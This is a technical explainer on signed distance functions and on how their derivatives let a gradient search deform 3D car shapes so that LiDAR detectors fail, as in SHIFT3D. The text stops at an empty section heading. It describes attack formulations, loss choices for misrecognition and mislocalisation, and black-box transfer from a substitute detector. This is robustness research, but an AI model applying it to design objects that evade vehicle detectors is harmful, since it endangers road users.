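# Signed distance functions in adversarial search: deforming 3D shapes to change a model's output

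## Shape representations, sensors and adversarial search

A signed distance function, or SDF, represents a solid object by giving the distance from any point in space to the object's surface. The distance is negative inside the object and positive outside. Computer graphics and robotics have long used SDFs to store and draw shapes. Since 2019, researchers have also trained neural networks to produce SDFs from a short list of numbers, so that a small change in the numbers makes a small change to the whole shape.

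Adversarial search means optimising an input until a model's output gets worse or reaches a value the searcher has chosen. The best-known examples change the pixels of a photograph. With an SDF, the search changes the shape of a physical object. The model that takes in this shape, or sensor data made from it, is called the downstream model. It might be the part of a self-driving car that locates other vehicles in a laser scan, or a network that predicts the air drag of a car body. The searcher starts from an ordinary car, computes how the model's output responds to each number that encodes the shape, and changes those numbers in the direction that makes the output worse. *SHIFT3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of search to find objects that fool a detector before such objects cause trouble on the road.

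### One sphere, three descriptions

A computer can represent a solid ball of radius 1, centred at the origin, in three common ways. An adversarial search can vary different quantities in each.

A point cloud is a set of 3D points with no connections between them. For the ball, it would be a few hundred triples (x, y, z), each satisfying x² + y² + z² = 1. A searcher can move each point independently, and can also add or delete points. The list does not include which points are neighbours or where the surface runs between them. In *DeepSDF*, Park, Florence and colleagues (2019) see this as the main drawback of learning from point clouds, which carry no information on topology (the number of holes and separate pieces) and are poorly suited to producing watertight surfaces.

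A mesh consists of points, called vertices, and a list of the triangles that join them. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, start their experiments from a unit sphere mesh with 162 vertices and 320 triangles. A search over this mesh can change the 486 vertex coordinates, but the list of triangles stays fixed. The sphere can therefore stretch, dent or grow spikes, but moving its vertices can't make a hole through it.

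The SDF of the ball is a formula:

s(x) = |x| − 1

where |x| is the distance of the point x from the origin. At the centre the value is −1, at (1, 0, 0) it is 0, and at (3, 0, 0) it is 2. The surface is the set of points where the function equals zero, which mathematicians call the zero level set. Here a searcher varies the function itself. Replacing the 1 by 1.1 gives a larger ball, and other changes give other solids, including ones with holes. Remelli, Lukoianov and colleagues (2020), in *MeshSDF*, trained a network on the distance fields of spheres and tori and then let gradient descent turn a sphere smoothly into a torus, a change that no fixed list of triangles allows.

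### What makes a function a distance function

The sign is a convention, and some textbooks make the function positive inside the solid. When it is negative inside, the function increases as one leaves the solid, so its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) points outwards. On the surface, the gradient is the outward normal, the arrow perpendicular to the surface. For the ball, the gradient at x is x/|x|, which has length 1 and points away from the centre.

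That length is no accident of the ball. Anyone who takes a small step h directly away from a surface is h farther from it, so the slope in that direction is exactly 1:

|∇s(x)| = 1

This is the eikonal equation. It holds almost everywhere, except at points with more than one nearest point on the surface. At the ball's centre, for example, every surface point is equally near, so the gradient is undefined.

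A function can have the same surface as an SDF without being one. The function x² + y² + z² − 1 has the same zero level set and signs as s, but at (3, 0, 0) its value is 8, where the true distance is 2, and its gradient has length 6. With a true SDF, a program that traces a ray of light can advance by the function's value at each step and never jump over the surface. The difference matters too for any rule that uses a change in the function to calculate how the surface moves, as the next section will show. A neural network only approximates the distance, and how well it keeps the gradient at length 1 depends on its training.

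Many programs accept only meshes, and a field is usually converted to a mesh with an algorithm called marching cubes. It evaluates the function on a regular grid, finds the grid edges along which the sign changes, places a vertex on each by linear interpolation, and joins the vertices into triangles using a lookup table. For their measurements, Park and colleagues used a grid with 512 points per side, which requires about 134 million evaluations per shape.

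### DeepSDF: one network for a whole class of shapes

Unlike a ball, a car has no formula for its signed distance function, so DeepSDF, the system of Park and colleagues, uses a network g(z, x) instead. Its inputs are a point in space, x, and a latent code, z, which is a list of 256 numbers that determines which shape the function describes. The network estimates the signed distance from x to the surface of shape z. It is called a decoder because it turns a latent code into a whole shape.

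Training starts with meshes of one kind of object, such as chairs or cars, from the ShapeNet library of synthetic models. The researchers scaled each mesh to fit inside a unit sphere and sampled about 500,000 points around it, most of them very near the surface, where accuracy matters. For each point they computed the true signed distance s from the mesh. Meshes made for display often have gaps and stray inner walls, which leave "inside" undefined, so the researchers discarded any with too many faces visible from both sides.

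The network itself is small: eight fully connected layers, 512 units wide, into which the code and the point go at the first layer and again halfway through. The loss for one point is

L = | clamp(g(z, x), δ) − clamp(s, δ) |

where clamp cuts any value off at −δ and δ. With δ = 0.1, a point half a unit away from the surface counts as 0.1 away, and the network wastes no capacity on getting such distances right. The price is that the output is a true distance only in a band around the surface.

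The unusual part is where the codes come from. Many systems train a second network, an encoder, to compute the code from the shape. DeepSDF has none. Each training shape i gets its own code zᵢ, at first random and close to zero, and training adjusts the codes together with the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ and all zᵢ: Σᵢ ( Σⱼ L(g(zᵢ, xⱼ), sⱼ) + |zᵢ|² / σ² )

The inner sum runs over the sample points of shape i. The last term pulls every code towards zero, which keeps the codes close together. Park and colleagues found this term necessary for a compact set of shapes. With it, the codes on a straight line between those of two chairs also produce chairs, with arms that grow or shrink gradually along the line. A trained model for thousands of chairs takes up 7.4 megabytes.

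To describe a new shape, one freezes the decoder's weights and optimises only the code z, starting from a random value near zero. Each step compares g(z, x) with the known distances at some sample points, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and updates z. In Park and colleagues' tests, this took about ten seconds per shape. The samples need not cover the whole object. Given a single depth image of one side of a chair, the fit returns a complete chair, because the decoder can produce almost nothing else.

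This fitting procedure becomes an adversarial search if the loss is changed from matching distances to lowering a detector's confidence. The decoder stays frozen, and gradient steps still update z.

*Mending Neural Implicit Modeling for 3D Vehicle Reconstruction in the Wild* (Duggal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) fitted DeepSDF codes to laser scans of real cars and found that two random starting codes could produce visibly different vehicles for the same scan. When the scan points were few and noisy, the optimisation sometimes left the region of codes that decode to realistic vehicles, and one fit came out half van, half truck. Adversarial search has even less protection against such failures, because its loss rewards a detector's mistakes instead of a faithful reconstruction.

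Decoders have since grown much larger. A single code captures fine detail poorly, so Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *3DShape2VecSet*, replaced it with a set of 512 vectors. For each query point, an attention layer weights and combines the vectors. Their decoder predicts only whether a point is inside or outside the shape, but many later models returned to SDFs. Hunyuan3D, a recent large model, uses 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers each, according to Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*. That is 262,144 numbers per shape, 1,024 times as many as in DeepSDF. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSVS-VAE*, test sets of up to 80,000 vectors and still train on distances cut off near the surface, as DeepSDF did. Rival methods that store features in a grid of small cubes need roughly 50,000 to 210,000 cells. *BladeSDF* (2026), a generator of blade geometries,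 still uses the older design, with a 256-number code and an eight-layer network of width 512.

### From laser pulses to boxes

A LiDAR sensor fires short laser pulses in known directions and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has covered 60 metres, and the surface it came from is 30 metres away. The range r, together with the horizontal angle a and the vertical angle b of the pulse, gives a point:

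(x, y, z) = (r cos b cos a, r cos b sin a, r sin b)

One LiDAR sweep over all directions gives a point cloud. In the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving recordings (Sun, Kretzschmar et al., 2019, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*), five LiDARs together produce an average of about 177,000 points per frame.

Little of that falls on any one object. The pulses spread out with distance, so the ball of radius 1 collects about a quarter as many points at 40 metres as at 20, all on the side facing the sensor. The dataset's harder test level includes objects with a single LiDAR point. The detector therefore receives a car's shape only as the points where a limited number of rays stop, and a change of shape that moves none of those points doesn't change the detector's input.

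A 3D detector takes the point cloud and returns a list of boxes. Each box has seven numbers (three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading), a class such as "vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To judge whether a box is correct, evaluators compare it with one drawn by a human annotator. They usually measure intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. If two identical boxes are 4.5 metres long and one is shifted forward by half a metre, their IoU is 4.0/5.0 = 0.8. With a shift of a full metre, the IoU drops to 3.5/5.5, or about 0.64. Waymo's threshold for vehicles is 0.7, so the box shifted by a full metre counts as a miss, even though a human would say that the detector had found the car.

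Suppose a scene holds ten cars and the detector returns eight boxes with scores above some cut-off, six of which match a car. Precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 0.75. Recall, the share of cars found, is 0.6. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and costs precision. Average precision (AP) sums up the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision p against recall r, in the formula of Sun and colleagues:

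AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

The maximum smooths out dips in the curve. A detector that found every car and returned no false boxes would score 100.

AP figures from different sources are seldom directly comparable. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) explains that on nuScenes, another public driving dataset, a box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, from half a metre to four metres, regardless of overlap. AP also varies with the measure used on a single dataset. Cheng and colleagues list PointPillars, a widely used detector, at 77.57% on the KITTI dataset when boxes must overlap in three dimensions and at 86.76% when they need only overlap as seen from above. A reported drop in a detector's AP from an altered shape is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule.

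### Adversarial search as an optimisation problem

Cheng and colleagues write the search for a harmful object as a minimisation with a side condition. In slightly more general notation:

minimise over p the sum, over scenes P, of L( f, G(P, S(p)) ), subject to Φ(S(p)) = true

Here p is the set of numbers the searcher may change, and S(p) is the shape they produce. G puts the shape into a recorded scene P and computes where the laser rays would hit it. The detector is f, and L is the objective, which falls as the detector does worse. Φ is a test the shape must pass, such as whether someone could build it. Summing over scenes favours a shape that works in many situations over one that exploits a quirk of a single scan.

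The choice of L depends on the type of failure sought. For misrecognition, Cheng and colleagues use −log(1 − c), where c is the score of a box on the true car. This is very large when c is close to 1 and falls to zero as c does. For mislocalisation they use the IoU, so that the search pushes the predicted boxes off the car rather than lowering their scores.

The search space is the set of values that p can take. p can hold point coordinates, the 486 vertex coordinates of the mesh sphere, or a latent code. Much of the difference between the methods in this field comes from this choice, because it determines which shapes the search can reach.

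Φ is hard to specify because no one has a formula for "a workshop could make this" that an optimiser could use. Researchers approximate it either by building the limit into the parameters, for example with a function of the vertex displacements that caps how far any vertex can move, or by adding a penalty to L. A common penalty for meshes is the Laplacian loss, the squared distance between each vertex and the average of its neighbours, which discourages spikes. A decoder also builds in the limit, as long as the code stays in the region where the decoder gives sensible shapes. Seiler and colleagues call movement out of that region during optimisation "manifold drift".

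How the searcher improves p depends on access to f. In a white-box search, the searcher uses the model's gradients to compute the gradient of L with respect to p, takes a small step against it, and repeats. In a black-box search, the searcher sees only the model's outputs. Cheng and colleagues handle this case by taking the gradient from a second, openly available detector and keeping a step only if it lowers the loss on the real target. Other black-box methods, such as evolutionary strategies, compare the results of many trial shapes without using gradients.

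With large decoders, black-box methods need far more computation than gradient-based ones. The simplest black-box method changes one number in the code at a time and measures the effect on the output, which takes 256 runs of the model per step for a DeepSDF code and 262,144 for a Hunyuan3D code. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, computes the derivatives for all these numbers in one backward pass. Seiler and colleagues therefore consider black-box methods often impractical at this scale and gradients a better fit. Backpropagation requires a usable derivative at every step from the code to the output, and marching cubes makes this difficult at the step from the distance field to the surface.

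### Small perturbations and visible changes

*OBJVanish* (2025) divides attacks on LiDAR detectors into three types. Spoofing uses special equipment to fire lasers at the sensor and create false echoes. Point perturbation edits the coordinates of a recorded scan, so it requires access to the data inside the vehicle. The third type, which includes shape search with an SDF, places a physical object in the scene. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found recent models as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as their predecessors. It also found that large voxel-based detectors, which divide space into small cubes, were more susceptible to structured shifts of the points than pillar-based detectors, which divide it into vertical columns.

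Most research on adversarial images involves changes too small to notice. The constraint is then a simple bound on the size of the change, and the correct label is known because two pictures that look the same should have the same label. Cheng and colleagues apply part of this approach to 3D objects, scoring a mesh by the total distance its vertices have moved, how smooth it is, and how much space it takes up.

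For shapes, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it looks natural. Inflating the earlier 162-vertex sphere by 10% moves every vertex by 0.1, so the usual measure, the square root of the summed squared displacements, is 0.1 × √162, or about 1.27. Pulling a single vertex out by a full radius gives only 1.0. By this measure, the sphere with a long spike is closer to the original than the slightly larger sphere is.

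Chen and colleagues do not require the changes to be invisible. Their altered objects differ physically and visibly from the starting object, but each still has a recognisable shape. A car with a lower roof and a rounder tail is a car that someone might sell, and a detector ought to find it. Allowing visible changes makes it harder to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, because a computer can check a bound on pixel changes, but whether a shape is still a car is a judgement. An SDF search relies mostly on the decoder to keep the shape a car, and the shapes the decoder produces depend on its training set.

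## How a change in the distance field moves the surface

An adversarial search changes the latent code z, but the downstream model's output depends on where the surface ends up. The search therefore requires calculating how far each surface point moves when z changes. The decoder outputs only a value g(z, x) for any point x, not the surface points. But every surface point satisfies g(z, x) = 0, so we can derive the movement from this equation.

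### Motion along the normal

Take a point x on the surface and change the code by a small amount δz. The field's value at x changes by (∂g/∂z)·δz, so x is no longer on the surface. To get back onto it, the point must move by a δx that cancels the change:

∇g·δx + (∂g/∂z)·δz = 0

Here ∇g is the gradient with respect to position. The equation fixes how far the point moves towards or away from the solid, but not how far it slides along the surface. A spinning ball shows why: every point on it moves while the shape stays the same, so the field cannot record the spin. As Berzins, Ibing and Kobbelt (2023), in *Neural Implicit Shape Editing using Boundary Sensitivity*, point out, settling the sideways part takes an extra assumption, for example that the surface hardly stretches. The simplest assumption is that points do not slide at all. Then δx is a multiple of ∇g, and solving for the multiple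 gives

dx/dz = −(∇g / |∇g|²) ∂g/∂z

One factor of 1/|∇g| scales ∇g to a unit vector along the normal. The other converts the change in value into a distance, which is shorter where the field is steeper because a smaller move brings the value back to zero. The minus sign is there because values are positive outside the solid. Raising the field at a surface point puts that point outside, so the surface moves inward.

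To check this for a ball, let g = |x| − r and treat the radius r as the code. Then ∂g/∂r = −1 and ∇g = x/|x|, so dx/dr = x/|x|. Every surface point moves straight outwards by as much as the radius grows.

*DeepMesh* (Guillard, Remelli and colleagues, 2021) proves the formula for any smooth field using the implicit function theorem. The theorem guarantees that n equations in n unknowns have a unique solution that varies smoothly with the parameters, provided the matrix of derivatives is invertible. Here there is only one equation for three coordinates, so the proof adds two more, which forbid movement along two perpendicular directions in the tangent plane. The rows of the matrix are then the normal and the two tangent directions, so the matrix is invertible unless ∇g is zero. This exception matters when a shape changes its topology.

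A year earlier, Remelli and colleagues had given a geometric proof for MeshSDF, for the case where g is a true distance function. Since |∇g| = 1 in that case, the derivative of a surface point with respect to the field's value is −∇g, the inward normal. In the proof, the field changes from g to g + Δg and remains a signed distance function. The old value at a point v on the old surface was zero, so the new value is Δg(v), which is by definition the signed distance from v to the new surface. The nearest point on the new surface is therefore |Δg(v)| away, outwards if Δg(v) is negative. As the change shrinks, the line from v to that point aligns with the old normal.

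The formula can also be used in reverse, to find a parameter change that moves the surface in a desired way. Berzins, Ibing and Kobbelt let a user specify how parts of a surface should move, then solve an ordinary least-squares problem for the parameter change that comes closest. The formula holds only for small steps, so they split large movements into several, and fewer than 15 were enough in their examples. They can also hold a shape's volume constant without computing it. The volume changes at a rate equal to the normal speed added up over the surface. For the unit ball growing at speed 1, this rate is its surface area, 4π, which matches the derivative of (4/3)πr³ at r = 1. Removing the component of each step that would change the volume keeps it fixed, to first order.

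### Fields that are not exact distances

A trained decoder only approximates a distance function, so its slope at the surface can differ from 1. For example, the field g(x) = 0.5(|x| − 1) has the unit sphere as its zero level set, but its slope there is |∇g| = 0.5. If a change in the code lowers g by 0.01 at a surface point, the surface moves outwards by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. MeshSDF's formula multiplies 0.01 by the gradient, which has length 0.5, and gives a movement of 0.005, a quarter of the true value.

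If the slope were 0.5 everywhere, a larger step size would make up for the error. A slope that varies over the surface does more harm, because the unit-gradient formula is off by a factor of |∇g|² at each point. With slopes of 0.5 on a car's roof and 1.5 on its bumper, the formula gives the bumper nine times too much weight relative to the roof. The update summed over all points may then fail to reduce the loss, however small the step.

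Dividing by |∇g|² removes the error and adds almost no computation, since the program has already computed ∇g. It also makes the method work for fields that don't measure distance. Guillard and colleagues tested it on occupancy networks, whose output runs from 0 outside the solid to 1 inside, with the surface at 0.5. Starting from a network's guess at the shape of a car or chair in a single image, they adjusted the latent code for 400 steps to match the mesh's outline to the one in the image. The Chamfer distance, a measure of the gap between two surfaces, fell by 12.3% for cars and 7.4% for chairs. With signed distance networks, it fell by 13.5% and 9.4%. The general formula therefore gives useful gradients for both kinds of field, although the experiment did not compare it with the unit-gradient version on the same network.

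The same correction appears in current work on shape optimisation. Sun, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Neural Optimizer for Shape Optimization and Inversion*, keep a set of sample points on the surface while the code changes. After each update the old samples lie slightly off the new surface, and the program pulls each of them back:

x ← x − g ∇g / (|∇g|² + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example with slope 0.5, a sample at distance 1.02 from the centre has the value 0.01, and the step returns it by almost exactly 0.02. A few such steps replace the extraction of a new mesh.

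The normal formula also limits how far a single update can move the surface. No point moves farther than |∂g/∂z| |δz| / |∇g|, so a decoder is safest to search when its output changes slowly with the code and quickly with position. Sun, Miao and their co-authors add random noise to the codes during training and prove that this makes the decoder less sensitive to code changes.

### Motion along a sensor ray

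A LiDAR point does not follow the normal. The laser fires in a fixed direction, so when the surface shifts, the echo comes from a different place on the same ray. Write the point as x = s + k e, where s is the sensor's position, e is a unit vector along the ray, and k is the range. Only k can change, so there is no sideways ambiguity to settle. Differentiating g(z, s + k e) = 0 with respect to z gives

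(e·∇g) dk/dz + ∂g/∂z = 0

and therefore

dk/dz = −(e·∇g)⁻¹ ∂g/∂z

Chen and colleagues use this formula in SHIFT3D to search for cars that a LiDAR detector misses. The formula doesn't depend on how the program finds the point where the ray hits, so the program can use any method, including a non-differentiable binary search.

The two formulas describe the same moving surface. Guillard and colleagues regard ray-based derivatives as a special case of theirs in which surface points move only along the viewing direction. If the ray meets the surface at an angle i from the normal, the range changes by the normal displacement divided by cos i. The two changes are equal when the ray arrives head-on, because cos i is 1, but when the ray skims the surface, cos i is close to zero and the range changes by much more than the normal displacement.

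For a ray that passes at distance b from the centre of the unit ball, e·∇g at the hit point is −√(1 − b²), so dk/dr = −1/√(1 − b²).

| Distance of the ray from the centre | Angle from the normal | dk/dr |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | 64° | −2.3 |
| 0.995 | 84° | −10.0 |
| 0.9999 | 89° | −70.7 |

Rays near the edge therefore contribute a disproportionate share of the gradient with respect to r. If parallel rays are spread evenly over the ball's outline and the loss responds equally to every range, the outermost quarter of the rays supplies half of the gradient, and the 1% that pass more than 0.995r from the centre supply a tenth. The average of |dk/dr| over all rays is only 2, but the average of its square is infinite. So a gradient computed from a few hundred laser points can change a great deal depending on whether one of them grazes the object.

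These large derivatives are also the least reliable. The ray at 0.995 has a slope of −10, which predicts that shrinking the ball by 0.005 lengthens the range by 0.05. The range actually grows by 0.1, and if the ball shrinks any further, the ray misses it.

Programs usually cap such values. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026), which recovers objects from images, clips the gradients of mesh vertices at the 99th percentile of their lengths. It also keeps the cosines at grazing angles from falling below 10⁻⁶ in the derivatives for surface reflection. In the ray formula, a floor that low would still let one ray count a million times as much as a head-on ray, so most of the limiting would have to come from a cap on the gradient itself. Such a cap makes the update steadier, but it discards part of the true gradient where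 the object's outline is changing.

### Marching cubes forward, a formula backward

Many downstream models, such as those that predict airflow, take a mesh instead of laser points. Marching cubes produces the mesh, and its interpolation step does have a derivative. Consider a grid edge whose outer end has the value gᵢ = 0.02 and whose inner end has the value gⱼ = −0.03. The algorithm places a vertex at the fraction

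t = gᵢ / (gᵢ − gⱼ)

of the way along, here 0.4. If the edge is 0.05 long and runs straight into the surface, raising both values by 0.001 moves t to 0.42 and the vertex inwards by 0.001, exactly as the normal formula requires.

The algorithm also determines which edges get a vertex, but it does so with a lookup that has no useful derivative. In each grid cell, the signs at the eight corners select one of 2⁸ = 256 arrangements of triangles. If both ends of an edge are outside the solid, the edge has no vertex, so no gradient reaches its two values, even if adding a new part of the solid there would lower the loss. The interpolation also fails near a change of sign. The formula for t is singular where gᵢ = gⱼ, which two values of opposite sign can approach only if both go to zero. At gᵢ = 0.0001 and gⱼ = −0.0001, the derivative of t with respect to gᵢ is 2,500, compared with 12 in the first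 example. Remelli and colleagues conclude that backpropagation through marching cubes cannot swap the signs, and so cannot change a shape's topology.

MeshSDF keeps marching cubes for the forward pass and ignores it in the backward pass. Going forward, the program evaluates the decoder on a grid, extracts a mesh and hands it to the downstream model. Going backward, the downstream model supplies ∂L/∂v for every vertex v, the direction in which moving that vertex raises the loss fastest. The program then feeds the vertices through the decoder once more to obtain the normals ∇g and the derivatives ∂g/∂z, and adds up:

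dL/dz = −Σᵥ ( ∂L/∂v · ∇g(z, v) ) ∂g/∂z (z, v)

Suppose a drag predictor would give a lower value if a vertex on the boot lid moved outwards. Then ∂L/∂v points inwards, its product with the outward normal is negative, and the vertex contributes a positive multiple of ∂g/∂z to the gradient. Stepping against this contribution lowers the field at that vertex and pushes the surface out. The full gradient sums the contributions of all vertices, and gradient descent moves the code in the direction that lowers the predicted drag fastest.

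The sum does not depend on how the program found the vertices, so any method of extracting the surface would work. DeepMesh uses the same procedure but includes the division by |∇g|².

The forward pass takes most of the computing time. In DeepMesh, extracting a mesh naively on a grid with 128 points per side took 785 milliseconds, while evaluating the decoder at 8,192 points took 4 milliseconds. Guillard and colleagues reduce the extraction time by starting from a grid with 32 points per side and refining only the cells that may contain the surface. Because the shape changes little from one step to the next, MeshSDF re-evaluates the field only at grid points that were close to the surface in the previous step. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of the grid's resolution instead of the cube.

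### Turning a sphere into a torus

Remelli and colleagues tested whether such gradients can change topology by trying to turn a sphere into a torus. With the decoder frozen, they ran gradient descent on the latent code and reached the torus with each of two losses. The first loss measured the distance between the current surface and the target torus. The second compared images of the two surfaces made with a standard differentiable renderer.

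A hole can form even though every term in the sum comes from a vertex on the existing surface and no vertex initially lies where the hole will be. This is possible because the same code controls the field at the surface and in the interior. The terms from the vertices move the code towards shapes whose outer surface fits the torus better, and the decoder has learned to give solids with such an outer surface a hole in the middle. Values along the axis rise until they turn positive, and at the next extraction marching cubes produces a mesh with a hole there.

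Guillard and colleagues repeated the test with less regular shapes. Using a decoder trained on a cow, which has no hole, and a rubber duck, which has one, they could turn one into the other. They did the same with a second decoder for a T-shirt, trousers, a dress and a sweater. In every case, the target was a shape from the decoder's training set. These experiments show that the gradient can move a latent code between shapes with different topologies when the decoder's latent space contains a path between them. An adversarial search has no target shape, so whether it opens a hole depends on what the decoder learned and on whether the hole moves the downstream model's output toward the search's objective.

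### Holes without a decoder's help

Without a decoder trained on other shapes, holes are much harder to open. In *A Theory of Topological Derivatives for Inverse Rendering of Geometry*, Mehta, Chandraker and Ramamoorthi (2023) recovered objects from images by deforming a sphere, using a separate field for each object. Ordinary derivatives can move only a boundary that already exists. In an image, these derivatives are shading gradients, which make small adjustments to the visible surface, and visibility gradients, which move the outline. In one experiment on a target with a single hole, shading gradients alone never produced the hole, visibility gradients alone produced it but not the details, and both together recovered the object.

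A harder target was a ball with three holes bored through it along its axes. The holes lie inside the ball's outline, where visibility gradients do not act, and existing methods struggled to open them. Mehta and colleagues solved this case by adding the topological derivative, which measures how much the image error would change if one cut an infinitely thin cone out of the object, starting from the camera and passing through a given surface point. In two dimensions, it is the error at that point with the object's colour minus the error with the background's colour. If the difference is positive, a hole there would reduce the error.

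The method cannot yet create new parts in empty space in three dimensions. When the object covers too little of a pixel, the program can work out the direction of the missing material but not its distance. Balancing the topological derivative against the ordinary one is also difficult. A latent code avoids both problems, but only for shapes its decoder can produce.

### Parts that merge or split

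The normal formula fails when two parts of a solid join, because the distance function has no gradient at the point where they first touch. For example, two balls of radius 0.99 whose centres are 2 apart have a gap of 0.02 between them, and the distance function is 0.01 at the midpoint. The gradient points right, away from the left ball, until the midpoint, where it jumps to pointing left. The midpoint has two nearest surface points, so the gradient is undefined there, as it is at the centre of a single ball. When the radius reaches 1, the balls touch at this point. In *Medial Axis Aware Learning of Signed Distance Functions*, Weidemaier, Norden-Smoch and Rumpf (2026) train a second network to mark where the gradient jumps, so that the network representing the distance function can reproduce the jumps accurately.

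An ordinary decoder tends to round off the kink. Its gradient at the midpoint between the balls is then zero by symmetry. When the radius reaches 1 and the balls touch there, the formula divides by zero. The proof in DeepMesh excludes this case.

Just before two surfaces merge, the gradient where they will meet is small but not zero. If |∇g| = 0.1 at some surface point, lowering the field by 0.001 moves the surface by 0.01, because surfaces about to merge move quickly towards each other. The general formula gives this movement correctly, but a few points near the junction can then outweigh the rest of the shape. MeshSDF's unit-gradient formula gives 0.0001, a hundredth of the true movement, but is more stable here. The small ε that Sun, Miao and their co-authors use in the denominator is a compromise between the two. An optimiser takes finite steps and samples a finite number of vertices,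 so it will almost always skip the exact moment of contact. This is presumably how the sphere got past that moment when it became a torus.

Surfaces without an inside, such as a shirt or a thin metal sheet, cause a related problem. Their distance field is positive on both sides, and its gradient is undefined on the surface. *MeshUDF* (Guillard, Stella and Fua, 2021) evaluates the field 0.01 away from the surface on each side and combines the two derivatives. If the value rises on one side and falls on the other, the surface moves towards the side where it falls. Vertices on a free edge need a separate rule that lets the sheet grow or shrink. The usual alternative, which DeepMesh uses for its garments, is to thicken the sheet into a thin solid, but this loses some accuracy.

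### Rays that start or stop hitting the object

The ray formula covers points that stay on the object but leaves out rays that start or stop hitting it. Suppose 100 evenly spread parallel rays hit the unit ball. If the radius grows by 1%, the outline's area grows by about 2%, so about two more rays hit. Their points jump onto the ball from whatever lies behind it, perhaps 30 metres farther away, and the derivative of the range doesn't describe that jump.

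The gradient from the ray formula leaves out points that the object gains or loses, and the effect of this omission depends on the downstream model. Each 1% increase in the ball's size adds two points. If a detector's confidence depends only on the number of points on an object, the gradient is exactly zero despite this increase, because moving the existing points along their rays does not change their number. A real detector uses both the number and the positions of the points, so the gradient captures part of the effect. Chen and colleagues' sum includes only the points on the object at the current step, and the program recomputes this set after every update. The search therefore accounts for gained and lost points only after they change, and the gradient cannot guide it towards shapes that would gain or lose points.

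For a single scan, the loss is a smooth function of the code except where it jumps. Averaging the loss over many slightly different ray directions would smooth out the jumps, and the slope of the averaged curve would include their effect. Cameras do this kind of averaging because each pixel collects light over a small area, so research on rendering has gone much further with the problem.

### How camera renderers treat silhouettes

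*3DSS* (2026) calls gradients through visibility the central challenge of differentiable rendering, the drawing of images in a way that lets gradients flow back to the scene. The standard solution splits the derivative of a pixel's brightness I into two parts. In the notation of Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs*, with θ for a parameter of the scene:

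dI/dθ = ∫ ∂f/∂θ dσ + ∫ v Δf dτ

The first integral adds up smooth changes in the incoming light f over all viewing directions. The second runs only along silhouettes, where v is the speed at which the silhouette moves sideways and Δf is the difference in brightness between its two sides.

For example, a white disc of radius r on a black background has total brightness πr², whose derivative with respect to r is 2πr. Points inside the disc stay white as it grows, so the first integral is zero. The edge moves at speed 1, the step in brightness across it is 1, and its length is 2πr, so the second integral equals the entire derivative. A program that differentiated only the colours of the points it hits would incorrectly compute a derivative of zero.

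The hard part is finding the silhouette, because a randomly chosen ray has no chance of hitting a curve exactly. An SDF makes this easier because, at a silhouette point, the field is zero and has a minimum along the ray, since the ray touches the surface without entering it. Wang and colleagues relax the first condition by accepting any ray whose smallest value lies between 0 and a small threshold ε. This widens the curve into a thin band just outside the object, and they divide the result by ε. The speed v is the value from the normal formula divided by the distance to the camera.

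On the white disc with r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the band has an area of 2πε + πε². Dividing by ε gives 6.31 instead of the correct 6.28, an error of half a per cent. If 10,000 rays cover a square of side 4 around the disc, about 40 fall in the band. With ε = 0.001 the error is ten times smaller, but only about four rays fall in the band, so the estimate fluctuates much more. Wang and colleagues accept the small error to get a steadier estimate, and found that their reconstructions still converged. The method needs little extra computation, because a renderer that steps along a ray by the value of the SDF already visits points near the SDF's minimum on that ray. The program detects when the value stops falling and starts to rise, then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the minimum.

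Other renderers deal with silhouettes differently:

- The method of *Differentiable Rendering of Neural SDFs through Reparameterization* (2022) changes the variables of the integral so that the discontinuities stay put while the scene changes. Its gradients are correct, although Wang and colleagues find that methods of this type usually increase the noise.
- Projective sampling, which *Integrating Learned Priors* uses within the renderer Mitsuba 3, takes rays that pass close to a silhouette and moves them onto it. For each pixel, the program spends 32 samples on the smooth part of the derivative and 8 each on directly visible silhouettes and on those seen through reflected light.
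- *DIST* (2019) gives rays that miss an object a gradient by using the smallest absolute value of the SDF along each of them. A ray that passes 1.2 from the centre of the unit ball has a minimum of 0.2, and this falls by 0.1 if the radius grows by 0.1. The loss can thus pull the surface towards a ray that does not touch it.
- NeuS and VolSDF turn the SDF into a kind of fog that is dense near the surface, so that nothing switches abruptly between visible and hidden. According to *Stochastic Signed Distance Processes* (2026), this removes the need for the outline masks with which researchers commonly supplement direct rendering of the surface.

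The silhouette part of the gradient is hard to use even when it is computed correctly. *Spline-Based Boundary Representations for Sparse View Reconstruction and Simulation Using Isogeometric Analysis* (2026) notes that, when the outlines of the rendered and target shapes differ, these gradients are so large that plain gradient descent on a shape fails. Optimizing a latent code should reduce the problem, because a large gradient at the outline can then only change the whole shape in ways the decoder allows, rather than drag out single vertices.

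These techniques are harder to apply to LiDAR than to images, even though the geometry is shared. A pixel's brightness is a sum over rays, so when a ray crosses the outline, its effect is the difference between two brightnesses. A detector processes the whole point cloud at once, so the effect of moving one point from the road onto the car depends on where all the other points are. The program would have to rerun the detector with that point moved to find Δf for a single ray, and repeat this for every ray near the outline.

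## SHIFT3D, a gradient search for car shapes that a LiDAR detector misses

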